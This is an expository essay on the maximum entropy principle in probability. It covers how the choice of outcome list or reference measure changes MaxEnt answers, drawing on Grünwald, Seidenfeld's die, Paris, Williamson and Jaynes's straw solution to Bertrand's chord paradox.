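Dividing the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives among the 50 states shows how much the weights can matter. *The Census and the Second Law* (Charman, 2017) proposes to do this by minimising the relative entropy between a uniform distribution of influence across individual people, as in a direct democracy, and the distribution that results when people have influence only through their representatives. Everyone in a state has the same influence, so we can treat the states as cells and their populations as weights. If seats could be fractional and no state had a guaranteed minimum, each state would get seats in exact proportion to its population. If the states had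 equal weights, each would get 8.7 seats, similar to the equal representation of states in the Senate. Both calculations maximise entropy, but the populations are the right weights here because the Constitution requires seats to go to the states "according to their respective Numbers".

Q may also be a probability distribution that someone already holds, perhaps from earlier data. The rule for revising it to meet a new constraint is called the "minimum relative entropy principle". Grünwald treats this as a special case of MaxEnt, since the formula is the same. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021) distinguishes the two because Jaynes meant MaxEnt as a way to assign probabilities from constraints and a fixed underlying measure, not from an arbitrary prior. The distinction is useful for Bertrand's paradox because a person with evidence for Q can cite it to defend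 the weights. Mr X and Mrs Y have no such evidence, and their weights come only from how they listed the outcomes.

### When two lists must agree

Once we specify the weights, changing the list does no harm, provided that the weights change with it. Grünwald proves this as his Theorem 2, which he describes as a simple extension of a known result. (He cites a 1980 paper by John Shore and Rodney Johnson.) It concerns two lists of outcomes, each with its own measure, and it has three conditions:

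- The lists have a common refinement.
- Both lists can express the constraint, which means that its function φ has a single value within each cell of either list.
- The measures are compatible, so we can get both by summing a single measure on a common refinement.

The conclusion is that MaxEnt gives the same answer on both lists to every question that both can express.

To see why, let M be the measure on the common refinement from which we get the measures on the two lists. MaxEnt on the refinement gives each outcome v the probability M(v) exp(λφ(v))/Z. Add up these probabilities over one cell of either list. The exponential factor is the same throughout the cell, so the total is the cell's weight times that factor, divided by Z, which is what MaxEnt gives when applied directly to that list. (If the constraint forces some probabilities to be zero, the exponential formula holds only for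 the other outcomes, but the grouping identity leads to the same conclusion.) The distributions on the two lists are both sums of a single distribution, so they must be consistent.

The proof is slightly more general than the theorem, because it shows that the two distributions are compatible even when the lists have no interesting questions in common. The rows and columns of Norton's board are lists of this kind, and equal weights on both led to a conflict. The conflict disappears if we instead give each square a weight of 1. The rows and the columns then both have weights 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, so the central column has probability 5/13 and the top and bottom squares have 1/13 each.

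The same repair works in the earlier examples. In each row below, the last column is the answer that the finer vocabulary gave.

| Event | Coarser list | Answer with equal weights | Compatible weights | Answer with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1; 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| Lives in France | France; British Isles | 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| Colourful | colourful; not colourful | 1/2 | 7, 1 | 7/8 |
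| Bird, if half of birds fly | flying bird; non-flying bird; non-bird | 2/3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| Bird, if 90% of birds fly | flying bird; non-flying bird; non-bird | 0.58 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.41 |

If Mrs Y gives "2 or 3" twice the weight of "1", she will agree with Mr X that outcome 1 has a probability of 1/3. She can do this without distinguishing outcomes 2 and 3.

Grünwald explains the theorem in terms of betting. Mr X's lottery has a ticket for each of the three outcomes, and all tickets cost the same and pay the same if they win. Mrs Y's lottery has only two tickets, "1" and "2 or 3". If these also cost the same, she can cover outcomes 2 and 3 for half of what Mr X pays, so it makes sense that the two should bet differently. The weights correspond to the ticket prices. If the "2 or 3" ticket costs as much as separate tickets for 2 and 3 together, the two lotteries are essentially the same game.

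The condition on constraints is necessary. Suppose that the average of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 is 2.5. With equal weights, Mr X gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.116. Mrs Y can't state this average on her list, because her cell "2 or 3" covers two different values. She can only infer from it that outcome 1 has a probability of at most 1/4. With weights 1 and 2, she would give outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 without this limit, so she gives it 1/4. They disagree even though their weights are compatible. This is no objection to MaxEnt, because Mrs Y lost some of the information in the average when she merged the outcomes.

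### Changes that make no difference

The weighted solution implies that some changes to a list, such as renaming its outcomes, do not affect the inferred distribution. If we label the faces of a die with letters, or measure a quantity in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the cells and their weights stay the same, and the constraint allows the same distributions.

Splitting every cell into the same number of parts also doesn't change the answer. If each cell becomes m cells, all the weights are multiplied by m, so their ratios stay the same, and the entropy of every candidate distribution increases by ln m. For two throws of a coin, we could record which face was up before the first throw. Each of the four sequences then becomes two cells, and six of the eight cells contain at least one head, so the probability of at least one head is still 3/4. Likewise, merging doesn't change the answer when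 every new cell combines the same number of old ones and the constraint has a single value within each new cell.

Splitting every cell into the same number of parts doesn't change the probabilities of the original outcomes. If Mr X and Mrs Y each divide all their cells in two, he still gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 and she still gives it 1/2. So we can't settle their disagreement by asking both of them to use more detail.

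With a constraint, some unequal splits also leave the inferred distribution unchanged, as in the last row of the three-outcome table. The weights there were 1, 2 and 4, which double at each step. The factor exp(λx) also changes by a constant ratio at each step, so a different value of λ offsets the doubling exactly and keeps the average the same. In general, if every cell has a positive probability, two measures give the same result under a constraint on φ exactly when one equals the other multiplied by c exp(aφ), for some constants c and a.

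Suppose we split the faces of a die, from one to six, into 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cells. This split leaves the inferred distribution unchanged only if we constrain the average. If we know that the average is 4.5, a six has a probability of 0.347 with or without the split. If we know nothing about the average, a six has 32 of the 63 cells, so its probability is 0.508 instead of 1/6.

### What the constraints fix

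In every row of the three-outcome table, outcomes 1 and 3 have equal probabilities. This follows from the constraint alone, so splitting outcomes cannot change it. A second theorem of Grünwald's shows that the constraints fix the expected value of a function if and only if the function equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the constraint functions on every outcome that remains possible.

For example, opposite faces of a die add up to seven, so if the average on top is 4.5, the average on the bottom is 2.5, however we list the outcomes.

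The theorem also covers probabilities, since the probability of an event is the expected value of a function that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. For rolling a six, this function is 0 on the other five faces and 1 on the six. It can't be written as a constant plus a multiple of the number of spots, because that would change in equal steps from face to face. So the average doesn't fix the probability of a six, and splitting outcomes can change the inferred probability. The exception is an average of exactly 6, which makes a six the only possible result.

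If we add enough constraints, they fix the probabilities of all the original outcomes. Suppose we know that the average of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 is 2, and that outcome 2 has a probability of 1/2. The other two must then have a probability of 1/4 each, and splitting any of the three doesn't change these figures. But here the constraints alone determine the distribution, so we don't need MaxEnt. Whenever the constraints allow more than one distribution over the original outcomes, some of the probabilities MaxEnt assigns depend on the measure.

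### Sample space or measure

So far, splitting outcomes has led to weights. We can also go in the other direction and turn weights into a split, as long as they are rational numbers. Mrs Y's answer of 1/2 corresponds, on Mr X's list, to weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Doubling these gives 2, 1 and 1, and we can get the same effect with equal weights by splitting outcome 1 in two. Her answer is therefore also what uniform-measure MaxEnt gives on a list of four cells, which is finer than his. Grünwald describes any rational-valued measure in this way, as an implicit change to another space on which the measure is uniform. (For continuous quantities, a density takes over the role of the weights.)

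Mr X's more detailed list doesn't give him the better claim, because someone can produce a finer list that supports Mrs Y. The theorem on compatible measures doesn't help him either. Under it, she can get his answer by using weights 1 and 2, and he can get hers by using 1, 1/2 and 1/2. In the colour example, we could keep the eight states and still give "colourful" a probability of 1/2 by giving each of the seven colourful states a weight of 1/7.

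In physics, both sets of weights can be correct, but for different systems. Banavar and Maritan, in *The maximum relative entropy principle*, consider particles that can occupy various energy levels. In a simple example, two particles can occupy two levels of equal energy. There are four arrangements if we record which particle is where, and three if we record only how many particles are in each level, just as in the two lists for a pair of coins. Equal weights on the four arrangements give a probability of 1/2 that each level holds one particle, while equal weights on the three give 1/3. As Banavar and Maritan put it, maximising entropy and coarse-graining "do not commute", meaning that their order matters.

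For coins, hardly anyone would use the three-cell list. For particles, the choice depends on their kind. Classical particles are distinguishable and follow the distribution that comes from the detailed arrangements (Boltzmann statistics). Bosons are indistinguishable quantum particles and follow the distribution that comes from equal weights on the sets of numbers of particles in each level (Bose–Einstein statistics). To describe classical particles by these numbers alone, we have to weight each set by how many arrangements it covers, which is N!/(n₁! n₂! …) for N particles with n₁, n₂, … in the levels. In the small example, the weights are 1, 2 and 1.

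Banavar and Maritan conclude that we should always maximise entropy relative to explicit reference weights, even when the list of outcomes is finite. They derive the weights from how the system changes over time. A level holding n bosons gains another at a rate proportional to n + 1 and loses one at a rate proportional to n. The rates of moving from n to n + 1 and back are therefore both proportional to n + 1. In the long run, these two moves are equally frequent, so n and n + 1 must be equally probable, and every number has the same weight. For classical particles, the rate of gain doesn't depend on n, and the same argument gives weights proportional to 1/n!.

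Banavar and Maritan also apply the method to ecology, to find the probability that a species has n individuals when we know the average population. Equal weights for all values of n give an exponential decline. But if births and deaths both occur at a rate proportional to n, the appropriate weight is 1/n, and MaxEnt then gives the Fisher log series, a well-known formula for species abundance. A version adjusted for rare species fits data from several tropical forests fairly well. Equal weights would also give the log series if we added a constraint on the average of ln n, but they point out that such a constraint has no basis in ecology.

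The fit to the forest data is some evidence for the weights, but their main justification is the model of births and deaths that supplied them. Banavar and Maritan admit that there is no general guarantee of finding the right reference weights or the right constraints. For a die, we might justify the weights by the symmetry of the faces. When Keynes asks where a man lives and tells us nothing about the countries, we have neither a symmetry nor a process to justify a choice of weights. We can convert equal weights on three countries into weights on France and the British Isles, or the reverse, but this gives us no reason to start from one list instead of the other.

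## Which sample space expresses what is known

When two lists of outcomes lead to conflicting distributions, a defender of MaxEnt can reply that one list leaves out something we know. That reply is hard to maintain for Keynes's man of unknown country, but it is plainly correct for some lists of a die's outcomes.

### Symmetry and physics

Suppose we turn a die before the throw, so that one face takes the place of another. If the die is a uniform cube and nobody controls how it lands, we have no more information about one face than about the other, so the two must have the same probability. Turning the die can bring any face to any position, so each of the six has probability 1/6.

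No turn of the die exchanges "six" with "not six", so the symmetry argument doesn't support a probability of 1/2. The argument also doesn't depend on how we list the outcomes. If we split "six" into cells according to where on the table the die stops, their probabilities must still add up to 1/6, however many cells there are. The principle of indifference has a weaker requirement and seems to apply equally well to "this book is red" and "this book is not red", even though nothing we could do to the book would exchange those two and leave our knowledge unchanged.

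Even if the die in Grünwald's discussion is loaded, our information is the same for each face as long as we don't know which one the loading favours. An average of 4.5 breaks this symmetry because it supports the high faces. But the symmetry can still justify equal weights before the average comes in, which is a reason to prefer 0.347 as the probability of a six over the 0.420 that came from splitting the six.

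Physics can also settle the matter. Grünwald allows that knowledge of a physical system sometimes picks out one underlying measure, a "natural way of counting outcomes", as it does for classical particles and bosons. (Jaynes hoped to settle even Bertrand's chords by symmetry.)

In each of these cases, a further fact determines the list or its weights. Two people who both know the fact should agree, but if only one knows it, they have different information and Jaynes's standard doesn't require them to agree. The objection must therefore rest on cases in which nobody knows such a fact. Grünwald notes that uniform-measure MaxEnt is the only version we can apply in those cases, and he calls it "the most problematic by far". This is a problem for the rule because Jaynes meant it for people who know little.

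### Seidenfeld's fourteen views

In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld uses the die to argue against MaxEnt. A person who looks at a die on a table sees the top face and one or two side faces. Seidenfeld sorts the throws by the number on top, and by whether that number is less than, equal to or greater than the number on the visible side face, or the sum of the two if two are visible.

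Six faces and three comparisons would make 18 cells, but some combinations can't occur. A one on top is always less than the sum of the visible side faces, so it has only one cell. A two on top is greater than that sum only when the one is the only visible side face, and it never equals the sum. On an ordinary die, whose opposite faces add up to seven, 14 cells remain.

We can check this by counting. Each top face has eight possible side views, four showing a single side and four showing two neighbouring sides. The middle columns below give the number of side views that lead to each comparison, and each nonzero entry is one of Seidenfeld's cells.

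| Top face | Less | Equal | Greater | Cells | Probability with 14 equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/14 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/14 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3/14 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/14 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/14 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3/14 |

Uniform-measure MaxEnt gives each of the 14 cells the same probability, so a one gets 1/14 instead of 1/6, and a six gets 3/14.

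The example supports Seidenfeld's general result that the MaxEnt distribution can change with the algebra of possibilities, which is the collection of events to which a reasoner assigns probabilities. This can happen even when every algebra compared can express the constraints and satisfies them. Suppose we know that the average throw is 3.5. On the list of six faces, equal probabilities already have this average, so each face gets 1/6. On the list of 14, equal probabilities have an average of about 3.93. MaxEnt therefore shifts probability towards the low faces to meet the constraint. The probabilities from one to six become 0.113, 0.191, 0.242, 0.136, 0.172 and 0.145, which makes a three more than twice as probable as a one.

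Mathematically, this is the familiar effect of splitting cells, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3. But the list with 99 regions of the table was obviously rigged to favour a six, whereas Seidenfeld's cells record something an onlooker can see. They also include all the detail of the six faces, and more. Anyone who tries to avoid the paradox by always using the most detailed list available would have to accept 1/14 here.

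### Paris's reply

Jeff Paris answers Seidenfeld in *What You See Is What You Get*. He and Alena Vencovská had tried to list the common-sense requirements on a rule for completing a person's partial beliefs, and they were surprised to find that only MaxEnt met them all. Paris came to see MaxEnt as "synonymous with 'common sense'" in such problems, so he needed to explain an answer as odd as 1/14.

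His explanation is that the 14-cell list leaves out most of what we know. MaxEnt receives only the information that exactly one of 14 things will happen, with no mention of a die, its faces or their sums. A person who knew only this would have no reason to favour any of the 14, so 1/14 is the right answer to the question as stated. Seidenfeld then uses our knowledge of dice to make that answer look ridiculous.

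Paris illustrates this with a solid that has 14 faces, some of which may be so small that they are only edges or corners. We know nothing else about it, and we want the probability that it will land on face 1. As before, exactly one of 14 things will happen, but now 1/14 seems right. A critic could repeat Seidenfeld's trick in reverse by sorting the faces into six groups, with face 1 in a group of its own. MaxEnt on the six groups gives face 1 a probability of 1/6, which looks absurd. The same two lists appear in both examples, and which one gives the sensible answer depends on what the cells stand for, so a finer list doesn't necessarily express more knowledge.

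Paris argues that anyone who includes the comparisons with the side faces as relevant should also include the matching comparisons for every other way of numbering the faces. There are 720 numberings, and nothing about the cube favours the one we use. With all these comparisons included, the probability of a one returns to 1/6. Paris and Vencovská discuss this at length in a 1997 paper.

The table lets us check the claim. Together, the 720 comparisons determine which side faces are visible, because any two side views give different results under at least one numbering. The full list therefore has 48 cells, eight for each face on top, and if they are equally probable, a one has probability 8/48, or 1/6. Seidenfeld's cells are groups of these 48 views. Some groups contain one view and another contains eight, so treating the groups as equally probable produced 1/14. The 48 views don't have to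 be equally probable to give 1/6. Seeing two sides is presumably more common than seeing one, but any weights will lead to 1/6 as long as turning the die doesn't change them.

Paris seems to be right about the die, but his reply works because we know that the die is a cube. His own account of symmetry makes this harder to see, since it concerns sentences and not physical objects. If we can exchange some sentences for others without changing their logical relations or what we know, then MaxEnt gives the exchanged sentences equal probability. For example, suppose we know only that the probability of two propositions both being true is 1/3. We can exchange the other three combinations of truth values freely, so each gets 2/9. Paris considers this principle "beyond reproach" and distinguishes it from the principle of indifference, which he thinks is open to the usual paradoxes.

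But 14 bare cells also have this kind of symmetry, because we can exchange any two of them and exactly one of the 14 still happens. The same is true of Mr X's three cells and Mrs Y's two. Every list without constraints is perfectly symmetrical in Paris's sense, so we need something else, like the rotations of the cube, to choose between lists. We have nothing like those rotations when the question is whether a man lives in France or the British Isles, and we don't know which further distinctions would restore the balance.

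Including everything we know may also fail to settle the colour example. According to Shackel and Rowbottom, Paris and Vencovská hold that a correct application of MaxEnt defeats the paradox there too. Suppose our vocabulary contains "colourful", "red", "blue" and "green", and we know that "colourful" means having at least one of the three colours. Eight of the sixteen combinations fit this definition, and seven of those are colourful, so MaxEnt gives "colourful" a probability of 7/8. The probability was 1/2 before we added the three colour words and the definition, even though a definition is not evidence about the object.

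Paris grants that nobody can write down everything they know, and that this is "a serious objection" to everyday uses of MaxEnt. We have to leave out whatever is irrelevant, and he has no precise rule for deciding what that is. He is sure that facts about his dog have no bearing on the throw of a 14-faced solid, but he admits that his only ground for this is a gut feeling. Fortunately, he says, people tend to agree about relevance. Anyone who really thinks that the 14 cells sum up what matters about a die should accept 1/14 and not blame MaxEnt.

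This is good enough for dice, because people agree. It is less convincing for colours or birds, where Halpern and Koller found two vocabularies reasonable. Paris also suggests that if the inferred probabilities conflict with common sense, we should look again at the knowledge we put in, or at MaxEnt. This is sensible, but it means that we recognise an inadequate list partly by its answer. We can't correct the list this way when we have no idea what the answer should be, which is when we most need a rule.

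### Different situations

Some people accept that both lists may be complete, but hold that people using different lists face different "experimental situations". Grünwald asked what counts as an experimental situation. If it includes the list, then two people with different lists are in different situations by definition, and no example could count against MaxEnt. Jaynes's requirement would then be only that people with the same information and the same list should agree, which is much weaker than he wanted. If the situation consists of the physical set-up and the evidence about it, then Mr X and Mrs Y can be in the same one.

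The defence is more plausible when the lists correspond to something the two people can do, such as playing Grünwald's two lotteries. But this justifies Mrs Y's 1/2 only as a way to spend money on tickets, and doesn't show that she should believe outcome 1 is as probable as its alternative.

### Vocabulary as evidence

A more ambitious way to deny that the information is the same is to count a person's vocabulary as information. The philosopher Jon Williamson does this in his version of objective Bayesianism, which he set out in a 2010 book and updated in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2023). On this account, rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, fit the evidence, and otherwise "equivocate" as far as possible between the basic possibilities. If an experiment has four possible outcomes and we know only that outcome 1 has a probability of 0.1, the other three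 share the remaining 0.9 equally, at 0.3 each.

If we merged outcomes 3 and 4, outcome 2 would get 0.45. Williamson acknowledges the objection that an arbitrary choice of possibilities makes the theory less objective. He answers that the basic possibilities are those expressible in one's own language, a suggestion he traces to Keynes's proposal to apply indifference only to indivisible alternatives. Languages evolve to help people represent the world and reason about it efficiently, so a language provides implicit evidence about the world. If this is right, two people with different languages have different evidence, and we should expect them to disagree.

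Bosons provide some support for this idea, since the list of outcomes that suits them leaves out which particle is where. But physicists chose that list because of experimental results, which we can state in any vocabulary. We would not infer that particles were bosons just because someone lacked names for them.

*How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?*, a review of Williamson's book, calls the argument from language "feeble". It points out that the world also affects our dreams and prejudices, yet we don't conclude that we can safely use them as inputs to inference. The objection is fair but somewhat harsh, since people do correct languages that work badly. A bigger problem is that it is hard to say what a language is evidence for. Having words for red, blue and green suggests that it is useful to tell those colours apart, but not that an unseen object is red with probability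 1/2 or colourful with probability 7/8.

Halpern and Koller present a case in which vocabulary has no such history. They grant that a choice of representation may encode the bias of whoever designed a reasoning system, and that machine learning researchers accept that learning from data requires some bias. They then describe two agents. One has sensors for temperature and motion, the other for colour and distance, and each uses a vocabulary that suits its sensors. Both can talk about the distance to a certain tree, and neither has made any observations yet. If vocabulary is information, the agents may reasonably reach different conclusions about the distance. They should also change their conclusions if they swap sensors before observing anything.

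Suppose one agent's vocabulary divides distances into near, middling and far, while the other's has only near and not near. With no observations, MaxEnt gives "near" a probability of 1/3 for the first agent and 1/2 for the second. If the agents swap vocabularies, these probabilities swap too, even though the tree has not moved.

A defender could say that the sensors are evidence, because an engineer must have had some reason to fit them, perhaps an expectation that many trees would be far away. But an agent that knew this reason could state it as a constraint, and an agent that didn't know it would have no grounds for the conclusion. If someone fitted the sensors at random, they would carry no evidence, yet MaxEnt would still give 1/3 and 1/2. Halpern and Koller take a compromise position. They think an inference should stay the same when one reasonable vocabulary replaces another, such as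 "red, blue or green" for "colourful", but they don't require this when "sparrow" replaces "red". This gives vocabulary a much smaller role than Williamson's view does, since both colour vocabularies count as reasonable.

### Richer languages

Williamson's proposal also faces a technical problem. A real language can refer to indefinitely many individuals, and each new one multiplies the number of combinations, so there is no finite list of basic possibilities. Williamson therefore orders the individuals and compares two distributions on the first n of them, for every n. One distribution counts as having more entropy if it has more at every n from some point on. Suppose we know only that there is a 0.7 probability that everything has a certain property. The remaining 0.3 then spreads evenly over the possible combinations. The first individual has the property in half of these, so its total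 probability of having the property is 0.7 + 0.15, or 0.85.

Williamson calls the known results on changing such a language "generally positive". Adding predicates doesn't change the probabilities of sentences that both languages can express, provided the premises are equivalent to ones that mention particular individuals and don't use "all" or "some". For example, if our only predicate is "colourful" and we add "heavy", the probability that an object is colourful stays at 1/2. This generalises the point about finite lists, where splitting every cell into the same number of parts leaves the probabilities of the original cells unchanged. Reordering the individuals is also harmless under fairly mild conditions.

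Yet the theorem does not apply to the colour example, because it covers adding to a vocabulary, not translating one vocabulary into another. One language has "colourful" and the other has "red", "blue" and "green" in its place, so they have no sentence about colour in common. If we keep "colourful" and add its definition as a premise, that premise can't be stated in the original language. Williamson lists how far such results can be generalised as a question for further research.

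A different rule for choosing among the distributions would not help here. *Invariant Equivocation* compares Williamson's rule, which picks the distribution with the greatest entropy, with Masterton's, which averages all the distributions that fit the evidence (their centre of mass). If we know only that a coin is at least as likely to land heads as tails, MaxEnt gives heads a probability of 1/2 and averaging gives 3/4. But without any constraints, both rules give equal probabilities to the cells of any finite list, so Mr X and Mrs Y would still disagree.

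The problem of choosing a language also affects rules that don't start from equal probabilities. Pruss (2026) discusses priors, or initial probabilities, that favour situations with short descriptions. Suppose a random process produces strings of symbols in some language, and we keep only those that describe exactly one situation. A situation's prior is the probability that one of these strings describes it. "All ravens are black" is short, so this method makes it much more probable than any irregular mixture of black and white ravens. Pruss finds such priors appealing for science because they favour the regularities on which induction relies. But a situation with a short description in one language may need a long one in another, and he thinks the choice of language is the big problem. Ideally we would use the language that "cuts nature exactly at the joints", but we don't know which one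 does.

Pruss's comment also applies to Williamson's proposal. We might well be right to let an ideal language influence our probabilities, but we would need to know a great deal about the world before we could identify that language.

### The cost of a second answer

A subjective Bayesian requires only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent, so it matters very little to them if vocabulary affects the result and no vocabulary is uniquely correct. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild proposes that people who are unsure of their own prior should describe which sequences of data would surprise them, such as coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. The method returns a set of priors that treat those sequences as atypical. Subjective Bayesians can accept having several priors because they never claimed there was only one.

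Lopez-Wild recalls that Jaynes wanted the prior distribution to be "independent of the personality of the user". A prior that depends on which words the user knows is hardly better in this respect than one that depends on the user's temperament.

Williamson holds a weaker view, on which evidence does not always fully determine rational degrees of belief. Oliveira (2010), in a review of *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism*, calls Williamson's version "atypical". Shackel and Rowbottom note that Williamson mentions Bertrand's paradox only briefly in the book before saying that non-unique probabilities in general do not trouble him. They object that the conflicting answers to Bertrand's question were supposed to have refuted Laplace's theory. Unless a substantive theory explains why non-uniqueness is harmless, they see it as "a polite term for inconsistency" and think Williamson's calm might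 be "mere whistling past the graveyard". They also think that objective Bayesians, by their very name, side with the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational degree of belief, but Shackel and Rowbottom leave open the wider question of whether it does.

Betting helps to show when several answers are inconsistent. Suppose a bookmaker pays Mr X a third of a pound for a promise to pay one pound if outcome 1 happens, and sells the same promise to Mrs Y for half a pound. The bookmaker makes a sixth of a pound whatever happens. But neither Mr X nor Mrs Y is certain to lose, and a bookmaker could make the same profit from two people with different evidence, so the profit doesn't prove that either of them is irrational.

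If one person accepted both prices, she would lose a sixth of a pound for certain. Williamson requires degrees of belief to be probabilities because this protects us from guaranteed losses of this kind. He can therefore allow different people to have different answers, but one person who knows both vocabularies has to choose one answer.

Williamson's rule about "one's language" suggests that an agent should use all the words she has. She will then change her mind whenever she learns to make a finer distinction. Suppose she uses the words "red", "blue" and "green", and gives an unseen object a probability of 1/2 of being red. Now she learns that anything red is scarlet or crimson or both. If she replaces "red" with these two words, the probability rises to 3/4. Williamson could say that the new words are implicit evidence, and they may suggest that both shades exist and that people have found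 it useful to distinguish them. It is much less clear why they should make her more confident that this object is red.

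## Continuous quantities and random chords

Adding "scarlet" and "crimson" to a list of colours still leaves a list. A length or a weight can take any value in a range, so there are no cells to count until we divide the range. To use MaxEnt on such a quantity, we need a version of entropy for continuous distributions, and the usual version depends on the scale we use for the quantity.

### From cells to densities

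A continuous distribution gives each exact value a probability of zero. We describe it by a density p(x), and the probability of a range of values is the area under the density over that range. The obvious way to apply Shannon's formula is to cut the range into intervals of small width Δ and treat each interval as a cell. An interval near x has a probability of about p(x)Δ, so the entropy is about

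−Σ p(x)Δ ln(p(x)Δ) = −Σ p(x)Δ ln p(x) − ln Δ.

As the intervals get narrower, −ln Δ grows without limit, so this entropy has no finite limit. Shannon's version for densities leaves the term out:

h = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx.

This is the differential entropy. A uniform distribution over a range of length a has density 1/a and differential entropy ln a, which is negative when a is less than 1. No other distribution on the same range has higher differential entropy. The proof is the same as for finite lists.

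It seems harmless to leave out ln Δ, since it is the same for every distribution. But we got it by making all the intervals equally wide in x, and intervals of equal width in x may be unequal in some other quantity z = g(x). Suppose g is an increasing function. Near x, z changes g′(x) times as fast as x does, so the density of z is p(x)/g′(x). Putting this into the formula gives

h(z) = h(x) + ∫ p(x) ln g′(x) dx.

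If we only change the units, g′ is constant. Going from metres to centimetres adds ln 100 to the entropy of every distribution, so the same distribution still has the highest entropy. For any other change, the extra term depends on p. It favours distributions that put their probability where g′ is large, because a short range of x covers many equal intervals of z there. The entropy inside merged cells had the same effect on finite lists.

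### The side of a cube and its volume

Teddy Seidenfeld, who devised the 14 views of a die, also has a simple continuous example, in which we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. MaxEnt over x gives a uniform distribution, so x is at most 1/2 with probability 1/2. But we could equally well use z = x³, which also lies between 0 and 1. MaxEnt over z makes z uniform. Since x is at most 1/2 exactly when z is at most 1/8, x is then at most 1/2 with probability 1/8.

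We can think of x as the side of a cube and z as its volume. If we divide the possible volumes into ten equal intervals, the lowest covers sides from 0 to 0.464, while the highest covers only sides from 0.965 to 1. So a reasoner who uses equal intervals of volume gives large cubes many more intervals than one who uses equal intervals of side length.

| Distribution | Probability that x ≤ 1/2 | Entropy over x | Entropy over z |
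|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in x | 1/2 | 0 | −0.901 |
| Uniform in z | 1/8 | −0.432 | 0 |

As with Mr X and Mrs Y, each reasoner can accuse the other of claiming too much. Other powers of x give other answers. If xᵏ is uniform, x is at most 1/2 with probability (1/2)ᵏ, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on k.

A constraint can bring the answers closer together. Suppose we learn that the average of x is 1/2. The uniform distribution over x already has this average, so the first reasoner's answer is still 1/2. The reasoner who works with volumes now gets a density for x proportional to x² exp(−5.07x), and a probability of about 0.528. The gap has shrunk from 0.375 to 0.028, but the choice of variable still affects the probability because the average alone doesn't determine it.

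### A reference density

Jaynes had recognised this problem in his 1968 paper on prior probabilities. His repair starts from a finite list of n points and lets them fill the range more and more densely. They need not be evenly spaced. If m(x) is the density of the points, about n m(x) dx of them fall in a short interval dx, and each has a probability of about p(x)/(n m(x)). Shannon's formula then gives ln n − ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx. We drop ln n, and what remains is

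H_m = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

This is the continuous form of entropy relative to an underlying measure, and m(x) corresponds to the numbers nⱼ for merged cells. A change of variable divides both p and m by g′(x), so their ratio, and therefore the entropy, stays the same.

A reasoner who spaces the points evenly in x will now get 1/2 whether she works with sides or volumes, because she also converts m when she changes variables. In terms of volume, her reference density is 1/(3z^(2/3)). A reasoner who spaces the points evenly in z has m(x) = 3x² and gets 1/8 either way, so each reasoner is now consistent, but the two still disagree.

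Without constraints, MaxEnt just returns the density m we put in, scaled so that its total is one, as it returns the weights we put in on a finite list. Jaynes noted that m is, apart from a constant factor, the distribution that represents complete ignorance of x, so it has to come from somewhere other than MaxEnt. He proposed to get it from symmetries and used the chords to show how.

### Jaynes's straws

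In his 1973 paper, Jaynes imagines tossing long straws at a circle on the floor and ignoring those that miss. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the observer's line of sight, the size of the circle or its position. Jaynes argues that if the question has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on any of these. He thinks it dangerous to be indifferent between events, because intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally possible. He instead recommends "indifference between problems", which means that two people who face the same problem in different positions should assign the same probabilities.

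Turning the circle tells us only that no direction is special, so what remains to be found is the distribution of the chord's distance from the centre. Let G(r) be the probability that this distance is less than r, in a circle of radius R. Now draw a smaller circle of radius aR around the same centre. Among the straws that hit the smaller circle, the fraction passing within r of the centre is G(r)/G(aR). If size makes no difference, this must equal G(r/a), the corresponding probability for the large circle. Only powers satisfy this condition, so

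G(r) = (r/R)^q

for some positive number q. The probability of a chord longer than the triangle's side is G(R/2), or (1/2)^q.

Random endpoints fail this test. If the endpoints are uniform on the large circle, a third of the straws pass within R/2 of the centre and so hit a concentric circle of half the radius. About 48% of the straws that hit the small circle make a long chord in it, while only a third of all the straws make a long chord in the large circle. A uniform distance from the centre (q = 1) and a uniform midpoint (q = 2) both pass.

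Finally, Jaynes moves the circle sideways by a distance b. A straw at distance r from the old centre, in direction θ, lies at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one. The density of straws in r and θ is proportional to r^(q−1) for the old circle, and would have to be proportional to |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for the new one. These can agree for all straws that hit both circles only if the exponent is zero, so q = 1 and the probability of a long chord is 1/2. If q were 2, for example, the same straws would have to become scarcer towards each of two different centres, which is impossible.

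Jaynes also tested his prediction with Charles Tyler by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The lengths of 128 chords, sorted into ten groups, fitted the predicted distribution very well. He expected this result whenever the tosser's errors are large compared with the circle, because someone who can barely hit a circle lacks the skill to produce different distributions on neighbouring circles. He accepted that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of lengths.

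### What the straws add to the question

The mathematics is sound, and 1/2 is surely right for badly aimed straws. It is less clear whether Jaynes has answered Bertrand's question. Each of Bertrand's methods gives the same answer for every circle if we apply it to each circle separately. For example, picking midpoints uniformly gives 1/4 for both a coin and a running track. The conflict arises only if the same straws have to cross both circles, and Bertrand didn't mention straws or a second circle.

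Jaynes came close to making this objection himself. Henri Poincaré had earlier looked for a distribution of lines that stays the same when we turn or shift the plane, and Jaynes conceded that the wording of the problem does not specify this property. His own argument was meant to derive the property from the fact that the problem doesn't give the circle's size or position. But this omission shows only that the answer shouldn't depend on size or position, not that the same distribution of lines applies to every circle.

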